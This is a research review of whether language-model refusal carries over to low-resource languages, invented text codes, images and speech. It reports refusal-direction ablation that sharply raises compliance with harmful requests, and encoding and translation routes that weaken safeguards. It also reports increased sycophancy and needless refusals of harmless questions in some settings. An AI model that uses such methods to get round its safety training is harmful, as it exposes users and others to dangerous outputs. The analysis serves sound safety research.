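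Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along $\hat r$ exceeds 3. This component averages 0 for harmless requests in both English and Yoruba, while for harmful requests it averages 5 in English and 2 in Yoruba. The direction from harmless to harmful is the same in both languages, but the average harmful request crosses the threshold only in English.

To measure separation, Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score. For each request, let $a$ be its average distance to requests of its own kind and $b$ its average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is

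$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

averaged over all requests, so that 1 means two tight, distant groups and 0 means complete overlap. English scored highest in all three models, at 0.50 in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest of the numbers fit the account badly. In that model Yoruba scored 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model refused far more reliably in German. Yoruba also beat German in Qwen2.5-7B, and came last only in Gemma-2-9B. The authors suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that isn't well separated, which can raise the score. That may be right, but it means that the score isn't a good measure of recognition. It counts distance in every direction, while refusal presumably depends on distance along one.

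Their interventions are better evidence. Projecting out the English direction sharply raised compliance in the other languages, and even in Yoruba it rose from 57% to 87% in Gemma-2-9B. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models had refused reliably. The effect was also specific. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the English direction cut refusals of harmful English requests from 99% to 2% but barely changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (68.5 before, 68.0 after). Removing one of two other candidate directions instead left refusal at 100%, and removing the other left it at 55%.

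The opposite change, adding the English direction, reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. These drops don't show that the model recognizes harm better, because adding the direction also pushes harmless requests toward refusal. In the example above, adding 3 would raise harmful Yoruba requests to 5, but it would also raise harmless ones to 3, which is the threshold.

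In a further experiment in six languages other than English, researchers took harmful requests that a model had answered and moved their activations toward the average for requests it had refused. The models then refused at least 75% of them. This supports the view that, in fairly well-covered languages, the later steps that produce a refusal work, but the activations of some harmful requests don't shift far enough to trigger them.

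### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only truly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three more: Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). It repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, also from 2024.

| | English | Belarusian | Yoruba | Bashkir | Tajik |
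|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests (%) | 4.9 | 24.7 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| Separation (silhouette score) | 0.356 | 0.169 | 0.085 | 0.046 | 0.065 |
| Compliance after adding the English direction (%) | – | 1 | – | 41 | 43 |

Separation follows behavior much more closely here than in Wang and colleagues' models, with only Bashkir and Tajik out of order. This supports the two-step account, but the evidence comes from only five languages in one model.

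The last row doesn't fit this explanation. Adding the direction gives the same push whatever the model has understood, so if only recognition had failed, compliance should have dropped to almost nothing in Bashkir and Tajik, as it did in Belarusian. It dropped by about half, much as it did for Yoruba in Gemma-2-9B. The later layers therefore also seem to respond less to the direction in these languages, unless a stronger push would have brought compliance close to zero. Some of the remaining compliance may also be garbled answers, because Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance. Even in Belarusian, which the model writes comparatively well, the 24.7% falls to about 16% when only successful attacks count.

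Removing a direction runs into the floor effect again, since little refusal is left to lose in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova therefore divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 0.920 to 0.991. The edit therefore eliminated 89% of the Tajik refusals ($\Delta = 0.071/0.080 = 0.89$). The table gives $\Delta$ for all 16 pairs.

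| Direction taken from | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The English direction reduces refusal in every language tested. The Bashkir and Tajik directions either have no measurable effect on refusal in those two languages or increase it. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language, but this is too strong for the Tajik direction, which removed 60% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The results for Belarusian and English are also more trustworthy. In Tajik, the model initially refused only 8% of requests (about 46 of 572), so an error of two percentage points in the compliance rate changes $\Delta$ by about 0.25.

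Still, the directions from Bashkir and Tajik are clearly weaker, and the way they are made suggests why. A refusal direction is a difference between two averages. If the model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in Bashkir, the true difference is small and chance variation between the requests swamps it. Suppose activations have 5,000 coordinates that each vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. With 128 requests of each kind, chance alone contributes a vector of length

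$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 5000}{128}} \approx 8.8\sigma$$

If the true difference has length $30\sigma$, the computed direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the true one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). If the length is $3\sigma$, the similarity is about 0.32. Real activations don't vary so neatly, but the computed direction is still more accurate when the true difference is larger relative to $\sigma$.

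The method is also less reliable in languages where the model rarely refuses. It chooses the candidate direction whose removal reduces refusal most, and with so few refusals, that comparison can't separate good candidates from bad ones. So an ineffective Bashkir direction doesn't show that Bashkir has its own refusal mechanism. Removing the English direction eliminates most of the few refusals that do occur in Bashkir.

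Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian. That knowledge helps much less with Bashkir than with the other two languages. How well the results hold in other models is unknown.

### Why similar directions don't guarantee similar behavior

The English direction has a large effect in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir direction is almost at a right angle to it at layer 30, where Ivanova took the English direction (a cosine similarity of −0.01). Part of the explanation seems to be that the similarity peaks at other layers. It peaks at layers 35 to 40 between Bashkir and English, and at layers 20 to 25 between Tajik and English, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a signal that the model forms earlier or later.

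The opposite mistake is possible too. Cosine similarity ignores length, so two directions can be perfectly parallel when harmful requests move the activations ten times as far in one language as in the other. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, use a measure that keeps the length. With $r_{\text{en}}$ as the difference between harmful and harmless averages in English and $r_\ell$ as the same difference in another language, it is

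$$\frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\text{en}}}$$

In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters kept less than 10% of the English signal, and sometimes the value was negative. The one exception was Llama in Swahili, which kept 27%. These values come from layer 16, so some of the missing signal may be in other layers. Amharic text also splits into so many small tokens that its activations may be distorted whether or not the text is harmful.

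Some of Oppong and colleagues' results look more like a failure to refuse harmful requests than a failure to detect them. They trained a simple classifier on English activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In Mistral, the classifier assigned a raised probability of harm to harmful Swahili requests, even though the activations for those requests had a negative component along the English refusal direction. Native speakers also found a case where Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in fluent, correct Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request. These results would fit a model that has learned to refuse only requests that are both harmful and in English. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, and recommend testing this explanation by swapping activations between prompts.

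If recognition and refusal can both fail, they may fail for different reasons. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* suggests that the amount of a language in the main training text could affect recognition, while the languages used in safety training could affect refusal. Low-resource languages tend to lack both kinds of training data, so comparing finished models can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require training models with each kind of data varied independently.

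### Why toxic language seemed an easier case

Earlier work had found that refusal carried over poorly even to Chinese, but a related edit, training models to avoid toxic text, appeared to transfer very well. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic English texts, then had them continue provocative openings in 17 languages. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama-3-8B, with less than 2% of its weights trained, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

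Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 MLP neurons. When active, some of these raise the probability of words on one theme, such as sex, in several languages. Manually reducing the activity of the 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also reduced their activity in nearly all of the languages.

Reducing toxicity with this kind of edit is easier than training a model to refuse. Toxicity lies in the words the model is about to write, so weakening the neurons that produce them is enough. Refusal depends on the purpose of a request, which can be harmful even when every word in it is innocuous, and it requires the model to produce something quite different from an answer.

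The choice of languages probably explains more of the contrast. Li and colleagues could test only languages that their automatic toxicity scorer supported, which left out low-resource ones, and refusal now also holds fairly well in most better-resourced languages. The results of Krasnodębska and colleagues, who used the same training method for refusal, are consistent with this. Within the 17 languages, detoxification varied much as refusal does. It worked best in languages whose sentences mGPT represents most like their English translations (a correlation of 0.73) and least well in Hindi, Korean and Czech. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) likewise found that transfer to a language depends on how much of the main training text is in that language and whether it shares a script with the language of the edit. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tries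 to use such overlap by training the internal pathways that languages share.

Detoxification by knowledge editing has proved less dependable. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods on six models and found that detoxification works only for certain combinations of model and method, both within one language and across languages. In some apparent successes, the edit had broken the model. Asked how to hack a cash machine, an edited model might repeat the word "Car" over and over, which an automatic safety classifier would count as a safe answer.

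## Does refusal hold when the same text is written in a code?

Translation is an imperfect test of whether refusal depends on a request's meaning, because it can soften the wording and the model may handle the new language poorly. Rewording a request in English can also change its meaning. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that indirect phrasing sometimes turned a harmful request into an abstract question. After the researchers controlled for such changes in intent, wording still affected safety, but less.

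An artificial code avoids these problems. If one fixed rule rewrites English text and another recovers it exactly, only the form of the request changes. A newly invented code is also unlikely to appear anywhere in a model's training, including its safety training. Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) use rewritten languages for similar reasons in *RASHID*, though they study how models learn a language from the prompt, not safety. Rewritten French keeps French grammar and word use, and researchers can convert the model's output back to French and grade it. Real low-resource languages are harder to compare, because a model already knows some of them better than others.

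Researchers already knew that encoding a harmful request can weaken refusal, but the rate of harmful answers alone is poor evidence of whether refusal carries over to encoded text. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a model trained with a method called SafeChain gave harmful answers to 45.23% of plain requests and only 0.23% of encoded ones. The model probably couldn't read the encoded requests, so a useful test also has to measure how well the model can handle the encoding.

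### Task skill and harmful answers

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured both skill and safety. They first adapted eight models to rewritten text, some by fine-tuning and others with examples in the prompt, then tested each model on the same material in plain and rewritten form. They tested skill with 100 questions each from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and GSM8K (math word problems), and safety with 100 harmful requests. They converted the answers back to English and counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both rated it harmful.

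Before adaptation, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on all three skill tests in rewritten form and gave no harmful answers. After adaptation, it gave harmful answers to 13.3% of plain requests and 74.3% of rewritten ones. Its skill scores changed far less between the two forms, from 62.7 to 53.0 on MMLU, 89.0 to 90.0 on ARC-Challenge and 83.0 to 88.0 on GSM8K. Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to 2.3% of plain requests and 43.0% of rewritten ones, while its scores on the same three tests changed by 7.3, 0.0 and 2.0 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 12%. It still did well on science and math in rewritten form but lost more on MMLU, partly because it often declined to choose an answer.

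Exam questions differ in kind from harmful requests, so Li and colleagues also wrote a harmless version of each harmful request, with the same topic and structure and about the same length. For example, they replaced an article on trafficking endangered species with one on protecting them. In the four fine-tuned models they tested this way, rewriting the requests lowered success on the harmless versions by 0.7 to 4.4 points and raised harmful answers by 51 to 64 points.

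This comparison is more convincing than the exam scores, which can underestimate how much a model understands. Qwen2.5-7B's math score fell from 75.0 to 4.7 when the problems were written in the code, but the model still completed 83.7% of the harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 67.0% of the harmful ones. It could evidently follow instructions in the code even though it could barely do math in it.

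### Runs without harmful examples

These results have a serious confound because the examples used to adapt the models included some harmful ones in the rewritten form, which could have taught a model to comply with harmful requests in that form. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the adaptation for several models with only harmless examples. Each cell gives the result in plain text, then in rewritten text.

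| Model | Harmful answers (%) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.7 → 40.3 | 42.3 → 41.7 | 69.7 → 72.7 | 67.0 → 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 17.3 → 49.3 | 39.7 → 36.0 | 80.3 → 77.3 | 60.7 → 59.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 → 11 | 89 → 83 | 97 → 99 | 97 → 96 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 → 28 | 90 → 59 | 98 → 93 | 95 → 90 |

When the adaptation leaves out harmful examples, the gap shrinks in some models but doesn't disappear in any of them. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 67.7% of rewritten requests with harmful examples and 40.3% without them. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 43.0% to 11%, so most of the effect in that model seems to have come from the harmful examples. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 12% to 28%, perhaps because harmful examples in its prompt had made it more likely to refuse.

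The Llama result is the cleanest. Fine-tuning hardly weakened the model's refusal of plain-text requests, which is evidence against the idea that any fine-tuning weakens refusal. Li and colleagues also tested whether the model just needed more practice at refusing. Adding refusal examples in plain text left the rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests almost unchanged, at 38.3%. Adding the same examples in rewritten form reduced it to 8.3%, with similar task scores.

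The gap has two possible explanations, and that control can't distinguish them. In the harmless-only run, the model learned the code only from requests it should answer, so it may have learned to answer anything written in the code. Alternatively, it may have failed to apply a refusal it already had. Refusal examples rewritten in the code would correct either problem. A better test would use a model that had learned to read the code from ordinary text written in it, without any training to follow coded instructions.

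The 40.3% figure also covers only part of what the model did. In one run with harmless examples only, Llama-3-8B complied with 41% of the rewritten harmful requests, clearly refused 10%, and did neither for the remaining 49%. Safety therefore held for 59% of requests if every answer that didn't comply counts as safe, but for only 10% if the model has to clearly refuse.

It is also unclear whether refusal failed when the model read the request or when it wrote the reply, because it had to do both in code. When Li and colleagues had the models write out each request in plain English before answering, harmful answers fell to 14.3% in Llama-3-8B and 20.7% in Gemma-7B. Refusal still worked fairly well in these models once the request appeared in English, even though they had translated it themselves.

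### Larger and newer models

Larger models showed the same gap. Harmful answers rose from 2% to 63% in Llama-3-70B and from 11% to 67% in Gemma-4-31B, while none of their task scores changed by more than four points.

Some newer commercial systems behaved differently. GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of the rewritten harmful requests and refused 70% of them in ordinary English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned no answer to prompts in this format, which Li and colleagues attribute to filtering by the provider. Such a filter protects users, but it isn't transfer in the sense used here. If a system declines everything in an unfamiliar format, its refusals don't show whether the model would recognize a harmful request written that way.

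### Sycophancy and social bias

Other trained behaviors besides refusal also weaken in rewritten text. Li and colleagues measured how often a model sided with the user's stated opinion against the reference answer. They also used BBQ, a test of social bias, to ask questions about two people without giving enough information to answer. For instance, a question might mention a janitor and a professor and ask which of them did better in high school. The right answer is that one can't tell, and the researchers counted how often a model picked the person who fits the stereotype.

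| Model | Sided with the user, plain → rewritten (%) | Chose the stereotype, plain → rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 → 68.7 | 2.0 → 15.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.0 → 70.3 | 7.3 → 28.7 |

The models' task scores make it implausible that the bias result comes from random guessing on BBQ questions they couldn't read. A model guessing among the three answers would choose the stereotype a third of the time, so Gemini would have to guess on about 44% of the questions and GPT-4.1 mini on about 82% to produce these increases. These figures don't rule out the possibility that a model misread only the part of a question that makes it unanswerable.

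Both models had seen harmful examples in rewritten form during adaptation. Because those examples concerned harmful requests, they are a more obvious explanation for compliance than for bias or flattery. But there are no bias or flattery results from runs without those examples.

### What the activations show

Li and colleagues tested whether adapted versions of Llama-3-8B internally represent rewritten requests as harmful. They trained a simple classifier on activations from plain text to separate harmful requests from their harmless counterparts, then applied it unchanged to activations from rewritten text. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for guessing.

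In layers 16 to 20, the classifier was about 99% accurate on plain text and about 80% accurate on rewritten text. In layers 0 to 7, it did no better than guessing on rewritten text. The harm signal is therefore present in rewritten requests, but it is weaker and appears later than in plain text. The 80% may understate how strong the signal is in rewritten text, because a classifier trained on plain text can't detect a signal that lies along a different direction.

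Other experiments suggest that the signal may come late because the model must first decode the request, which requires its early layers and continues in later ones. When the researchers switched off the changes that fine-tuning had made to the first eight layers, the model's success at recovering the plain text fell from 85.3% to 2.3%, while its plain-text task score stayed intact. When they kept only those changes, success was 48.7%.

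To test whether the weak signal affects behavior, Li and colleagues copied selected activations from the plain version of each harmful request into the model's run on the rewritten version. Harmful answers fell from 52% to 2% in the model adapted without harmful examples, and from 68% to 8% in the model adapted with them. Both models could therefore refuse rewritten requests once they had the plain-text activations. But those activations carry information both that the request is harmful and that the text is ordinary English, and either could have restored refusal. Copying in activations from a harmless plain request would help separate the two, because any resulting refusals couldn't come from a harm signal in the copied activations.

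*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, the signal that a request is sensitive or harmful forms at layers 15 and 16. A component at layer 17 then helps start the refusal, and later components strengthen it. If encoding a request delays the harm signal in a model like this, the signal could arrive after the step that starts the refusal. But refusal does not depend on the layer-17 component alone, and replacing its activations changed the measured effect by only about 1%.

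### Weak recognition or training tied to form?

The results for low-resource languages and the classifier both suggest weak recognition as an explanation, but it doesn't easily explain the harmful answers on its own, because the models understood the code well. Llama-3-8B completed 87.3% of the harmless requests in rewritten form, and a model has to understand a harmful request reasonably well to give an answer that two judges rate as harmful. If poor reading were the only cause, harmful answers should have fallen as Llama-3-8B learned the code, but they rose along with its task scores and stayed high. This evidence isn't decisive, because that run included harmful examples.

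The other explanation is that safety training ties refusal to the forms in its examples. This fits the finding that refusal examples helped when they were in code but hardly helped in plain text. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* found that rewording led models to answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, which also fits this explanation. Poor recognition of harm would explain the answers to harmful requests more easily than the refusals of harmless ones.

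The two explanations are compatible, and the internal evidence suggests how they could combine. Training on plain English may produce a refusal mechanism that relies on a strong harm signal at a particular depth in the model. When a request is written in a code, the model might understand it in time to answer, but the harm signal might come too late or be too weak to trigger refusal. This is the most plausible reading, although nobody has shown the whole sequence in one model.

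The gap may also exist partly because safe behavior is harder to generalize than skill. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that models imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but had considerably more trouble generalizing the safe behavior to new tasks.

If training makes refusal depend on a request's form, varying the form independently of the request's purpose should weaken that dependence. In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on harmful and harmless requests presented in the same set of forms, so that the form did not indicate whether to refuse. The models also learned to restate the underlying request before responding. On 15 types of attack absent from this training, one version of the method reduced the attacks' average success rate from 47.2% to 12.4%.

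In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals on a test of harmless but suspicious-looking requests fell from 25.7% to 17.4%, so the drop didn't come from refusing more of everything. In Llama-3.1-8B they rose from 30.9% to 38.9%, so the better safety came with more needless refusals. Restating the request may account for much of the benefit, as writing it out in plain English did for Li and colleagues. Wu and colleagues worked mainly with forms that models already understand, such as role-play, so their results don't show that refusal would extend to a code the model has only just learned.

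## Does refusal learned from text hold for images and speech?

A request written in code still enters the model as text tokens, but pictures and sound need converting first. An encoder, a separate network trained on images or audio, turns the input into vectors. A projector, usually a small network, then maps these into the space of the language model's own token vectors. The language model works on a single sequence,

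$$[\,P(E(\text{image})),\ \text{tok}(\text{request})\,]$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector and $\text{tok}$ the usual conversion of text. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, report that Qwen3-VL-8B turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 256 vectors, which is one for each square of 32 by 32 pixels. From there on, picture and text pass through the same layers.

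Refusal training on text carries over to a picture only if the picture's vectors produce the activations that refusal depends on. Developers usually train the projector on captions and harmless questions about pictures. A projector can do well on these without producing the harm signal that harmful typed requests produce.

How well refusal carries over may also depend on the model's design. Many vision-language models are *adapted*, meaning that the developer attached an encoder to a finished text model. *Natively multimodal* models learn from text and other media together from the start, which gives them more opportunity to form a shared representation. Some speech systems transcribe speech first and give the language model only the text, so refusal should carry over almost completely, except where the transcript has errors or the harm lies in the tone of voice.

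### Typed requests and pictured ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten open vision-language models on 472 harmful requests. Each model received the request as typed text, as a picture of that text, and as a picture of a related scene. Both kinds of picture came with the same neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown, so the harmful content was only in the picture. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, as judged by GPT-4o.

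| Model | Design | Typed request | Picture of the text | Picture of a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapted | 90.7 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | adapted | 85.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | adapted | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | adapted | 97.8 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | adapted | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | adapted | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | native | 99.6 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
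| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | native | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | native | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | native | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

On average, the models refused 93% of typed requests, 88% of requests shown as text in an image and 65% of those shown as a scene. Refusal carries over well when the model can read the request in the image, but much less well when it has to recognize harm in a scene. Native models did no better on scenes, refusing 61% on average compared with 68% for adapted models. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B differ by more than 40 points, so later training probably matters more than when the model first saw images.

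The comparison with scenes is not quite fair. A photograph of a weapon gives less evidence of what the user wants than a typed request does, and the judge had to label every reply as either refusing or complying, though a list of harmless steps fits neither label well. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as typed text, which raises the scores for typed text. Developers may have trained refusal on images as well, so the figures don't show how much of it carried over from text.

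Adding a picture to a typed harmful request made little difference to the refusal rate in most models, but a harmful picture lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 90.7% to 76.9%. *Steering to Say No* (2026) also reports that images contribute only weakly to refusal. However, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including GPT-5, refused text-only prompts more often than prompts with images.

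### What a blank picture does

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of adding an image by attaching the same blank white one to every request. The image contains nothing to recognize, so a model whose responses depended only on the request would behave as before. They tested harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as privacy and self-harm, and harmful requests built in a similar way. Each cell gives the percentage without the image, then with it.

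| Model | Harmless but sensitive questions refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

Three of these commercial models became much more cautious, and the fourth hardly changed. Refusals of entirely neutral instructions rose by at most two points in every model except Flash-Lite. Two open models became less cautious instead. With the blank image, harmful answers rose from 48% to 81% in Pixtral-12B and by 39 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

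Some refusals by commercial systems come from a separate filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that an input filter produced half of Claude Opus 5's refusals on a large set of text prompts. But a filter can't explain the whole effect of the blank image, because refusals of sensitive but harmless questions still rose by 28 to 32 points when Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own machines without a filter. The extra input length isn't the cause either. In one run, the model refused 54% of these questions without an image, 54% with about 2,300 tokens of filler text and 86% with a blank image of about the same length.

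### Spoken requests

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, gave six open speech models harmful requests read by a synthetic voice. Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them, DeSTA2.5 87%, Ultravox 83%, Audio Flamingo 3 68%, Voxtral 60%, and LLaMA-Omni almost none. These rates don't show how much refusal carried over from text to speech, because there are no refusal rates for the same requests in typed form.

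They do show that a text model's refusal training doesn't fully determine how a speech model built on it will behave. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni are both built on the Qwen2.5-7B text model, yet their refusal rates differ by 32 points. DeSTA2.5 gives an unchanged Llama 3.1 model a transcript as well as vectors from the sound, and it refused only slightly more often than Ultravox, which also uses Llama 3.1. The model might have refused typed requests no more often, so this isn't evidence that transcription fails to preserve refusal.

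To find where refusal of speech depends on the model's activations, Foo and Lee removed a refusal direction at one point at a time. They measured

$$G = \log\frac{P(\text{reply opens like a refusal})}{P(\text{reply opens like an answer})}$$

from the probabilities of the first word. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered $G$ from 6.85 to −0.25. The odds of a refusal thus went from more than 900 to 1 to slightly below even. Removing the corresponding direction at the projector changed $G$ by only 0.013. A direction computed from typed requests had 99% of the effect on spoken ones, so refusal of speech in this model seems to rely on a mechanism that it also uses for text.

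Much of the effect may have come from differences in wording. The harmless comparison requests followed templates, and with naturally worded ones, $G$ fell by only 1.79. All the speech was typed text read aloud word for word, which the model could have turned into something like an internal transcript. The first word is also an imperfect guide to behavior. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers but none of DeSTA2.5's, although $G$ fell by a similar amount in both.

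### Searching for safety neurons

Li and colleagues asked whether the parts of a vision-language model that drive refusal of text also drive refusal of pictures. They treated each single number in the outputs of a layer's MLP and attention components as a neuron, which gives about a million candidates per model. Their search had four steps:

1. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered. They kept about 2,000 neurons whose values differed most between the two groups, and tested up to 500 of these.
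2. For each one, they replaced the neuron's value with its average on harmless requests. They recorded how far this lowered the probability that the reply opened like a refusal, averaged over 250 harmful requests.
3. They did the same to 300 control neurons and computed $Z = (\Delta - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is the candidate's average effect and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' effects. They confirmed a neuron only if its effect was significantly larger than the controls' after a correction for testing many neurons.
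4. They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, to find backups that take over when the main neurons stop working. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons.

They ran this search once with 900 harmful typed requests and once with 2,417 harmful pictures, each paired with the same neutral question. Then they switched off all the confirmed neurons together and measured refusal again.

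| | Search with text | Search with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed neurons per model | 48 to 130 (average 88) | 0 to 9 (average 4) |
| Fall in refusal on new examples from the same datasets (points) | 9 to 33 | 3 to 40 |
| Fall in refusal on other datasets (points) | 2 to 21 | at most 6, with slight rises in some models |

The neurons found in the text search, less than 0.01% of the total, also affect refusal on data that wasn't used to find them. The neurons found in the picture search mostly don't, which suggests they respond to features of those particular pictures.

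When Li and colleagues switched off the text neurons, refusal of pictures of harmful scenes paired with a neutral question fell from 65% to 46% on average, a relative drop of 30%. Refusal of typed harmful requests, averaged over versions with and without images, fell from 92% to 49%, a relative drop of 47%. Refusal of pictured harm therefore runs partly through the mechanism that handles text, and there seems to be no compact mechanism specific to pictures.

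The picture search can miss neurons that matter for refusing pictures. It confirmed at most nine neurons in any model, yet switching off the text neurons together clearly affects refusal of pictures. The missed neurons probably have too small an effect individually to pass the test. The search would also miss anything in the encoder or projector, and it read activations only at the last token of the input.

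The count of zero is more informative for Gemma-4-31B than for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90% of the pictures used in the search, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7%, so it had little refusal to trace. One dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures, which may be why the few confirmed neurons had so little effect elsewhere.

In some models, switching off the text neurons mostly removed stock refusal phrases rather than the refusals themselves. Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate on new requests fell by 23.5 points when refusals were counted by phrases such as "I cannot", but by only 2 points when GPT-4o judged the replies.

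### Five directions or fifty?

Li and colleagues also searched the residual stream for the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, and projected out increasing numbers of them at one layer. They conclude that about five directions capture text safety, while capturing visual safety takes at least 50. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points.

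| Directions removed | 1 | 5 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −1 | −5 | −6 | −7 |
| Text, random directions | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Pictures | −30 | −33 | −53 | −43 |
| Pictures, random directions | −5 | −11 | −25 | −16 |

The results for random directions undermine this conclusion. When their effect is subtracted, removing one picture direction lowers refusal by 25 points and removing 50 lowers it by 28, so a single direction accounts for nearly all of the drop. Removing the text directions barely affects refusal, perhaps because later layers restore what one layer loses. In three other models, the effect on pictures was 9 to 35 points larger when 50 directions were removed than when five were, but there are no random directions to compare with. The neuron search is better evidence that visual safety is diffuse.

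### Recognizing harm without refusing

If a model refuses harmful requests less reliably when they come as pictures, it might be failing to recognize the harm. Results from a separate safety classifier suggest that recognition, at least, can carry over well from one medium to another. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio to label inputs as safe or unsafe and explain why. They also trained versions with one of the four media left out, then tested each version on the missing medium to see whether the training transferred.

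The average F1 score (out of 100) was 79.4 on media left out of training and 81.8 on media included in it. These averages match the scores for text, images and video, without audio. Including audio lowers them to 75.8 and 77.5, still a gap of only about two points. On images, the original model scored 56.3, compared with 76.8 after training without images and 78.3 after training with them. If these image scores came from the same test, training on the other media produced 20.5 of the 22 points gained, a normalized transfer of 0.93.

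This is a much easier test than whether refusal learned from text alone carries over to images. The version trained without images still learned from video, which consists of images, and one of the two audio tests used spoken copies of text prompts. The original model had also learned to process all four media before the safety training began.

Still, there are good reasons to expect recognition of harm to carry over more easily than refusal. The classifier has to classify every input as safe or unsafe, so its output depends directly on whatever harm signal is present. It is also trained on several media, which makes it less likely to rely on signs of harm found in only one. A chat model also has to answer questions, and it refuses only when the harm signal is strong enough to override that task. If its refusal examples were all typed, it could also have learned to refuse only requests that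 are both harmful and typed, like the earlier rule that required both harm and English. Testing a classifier trained on text alone would show how much of OmniGuard's advantage comes from its task and how much from its more varied training.

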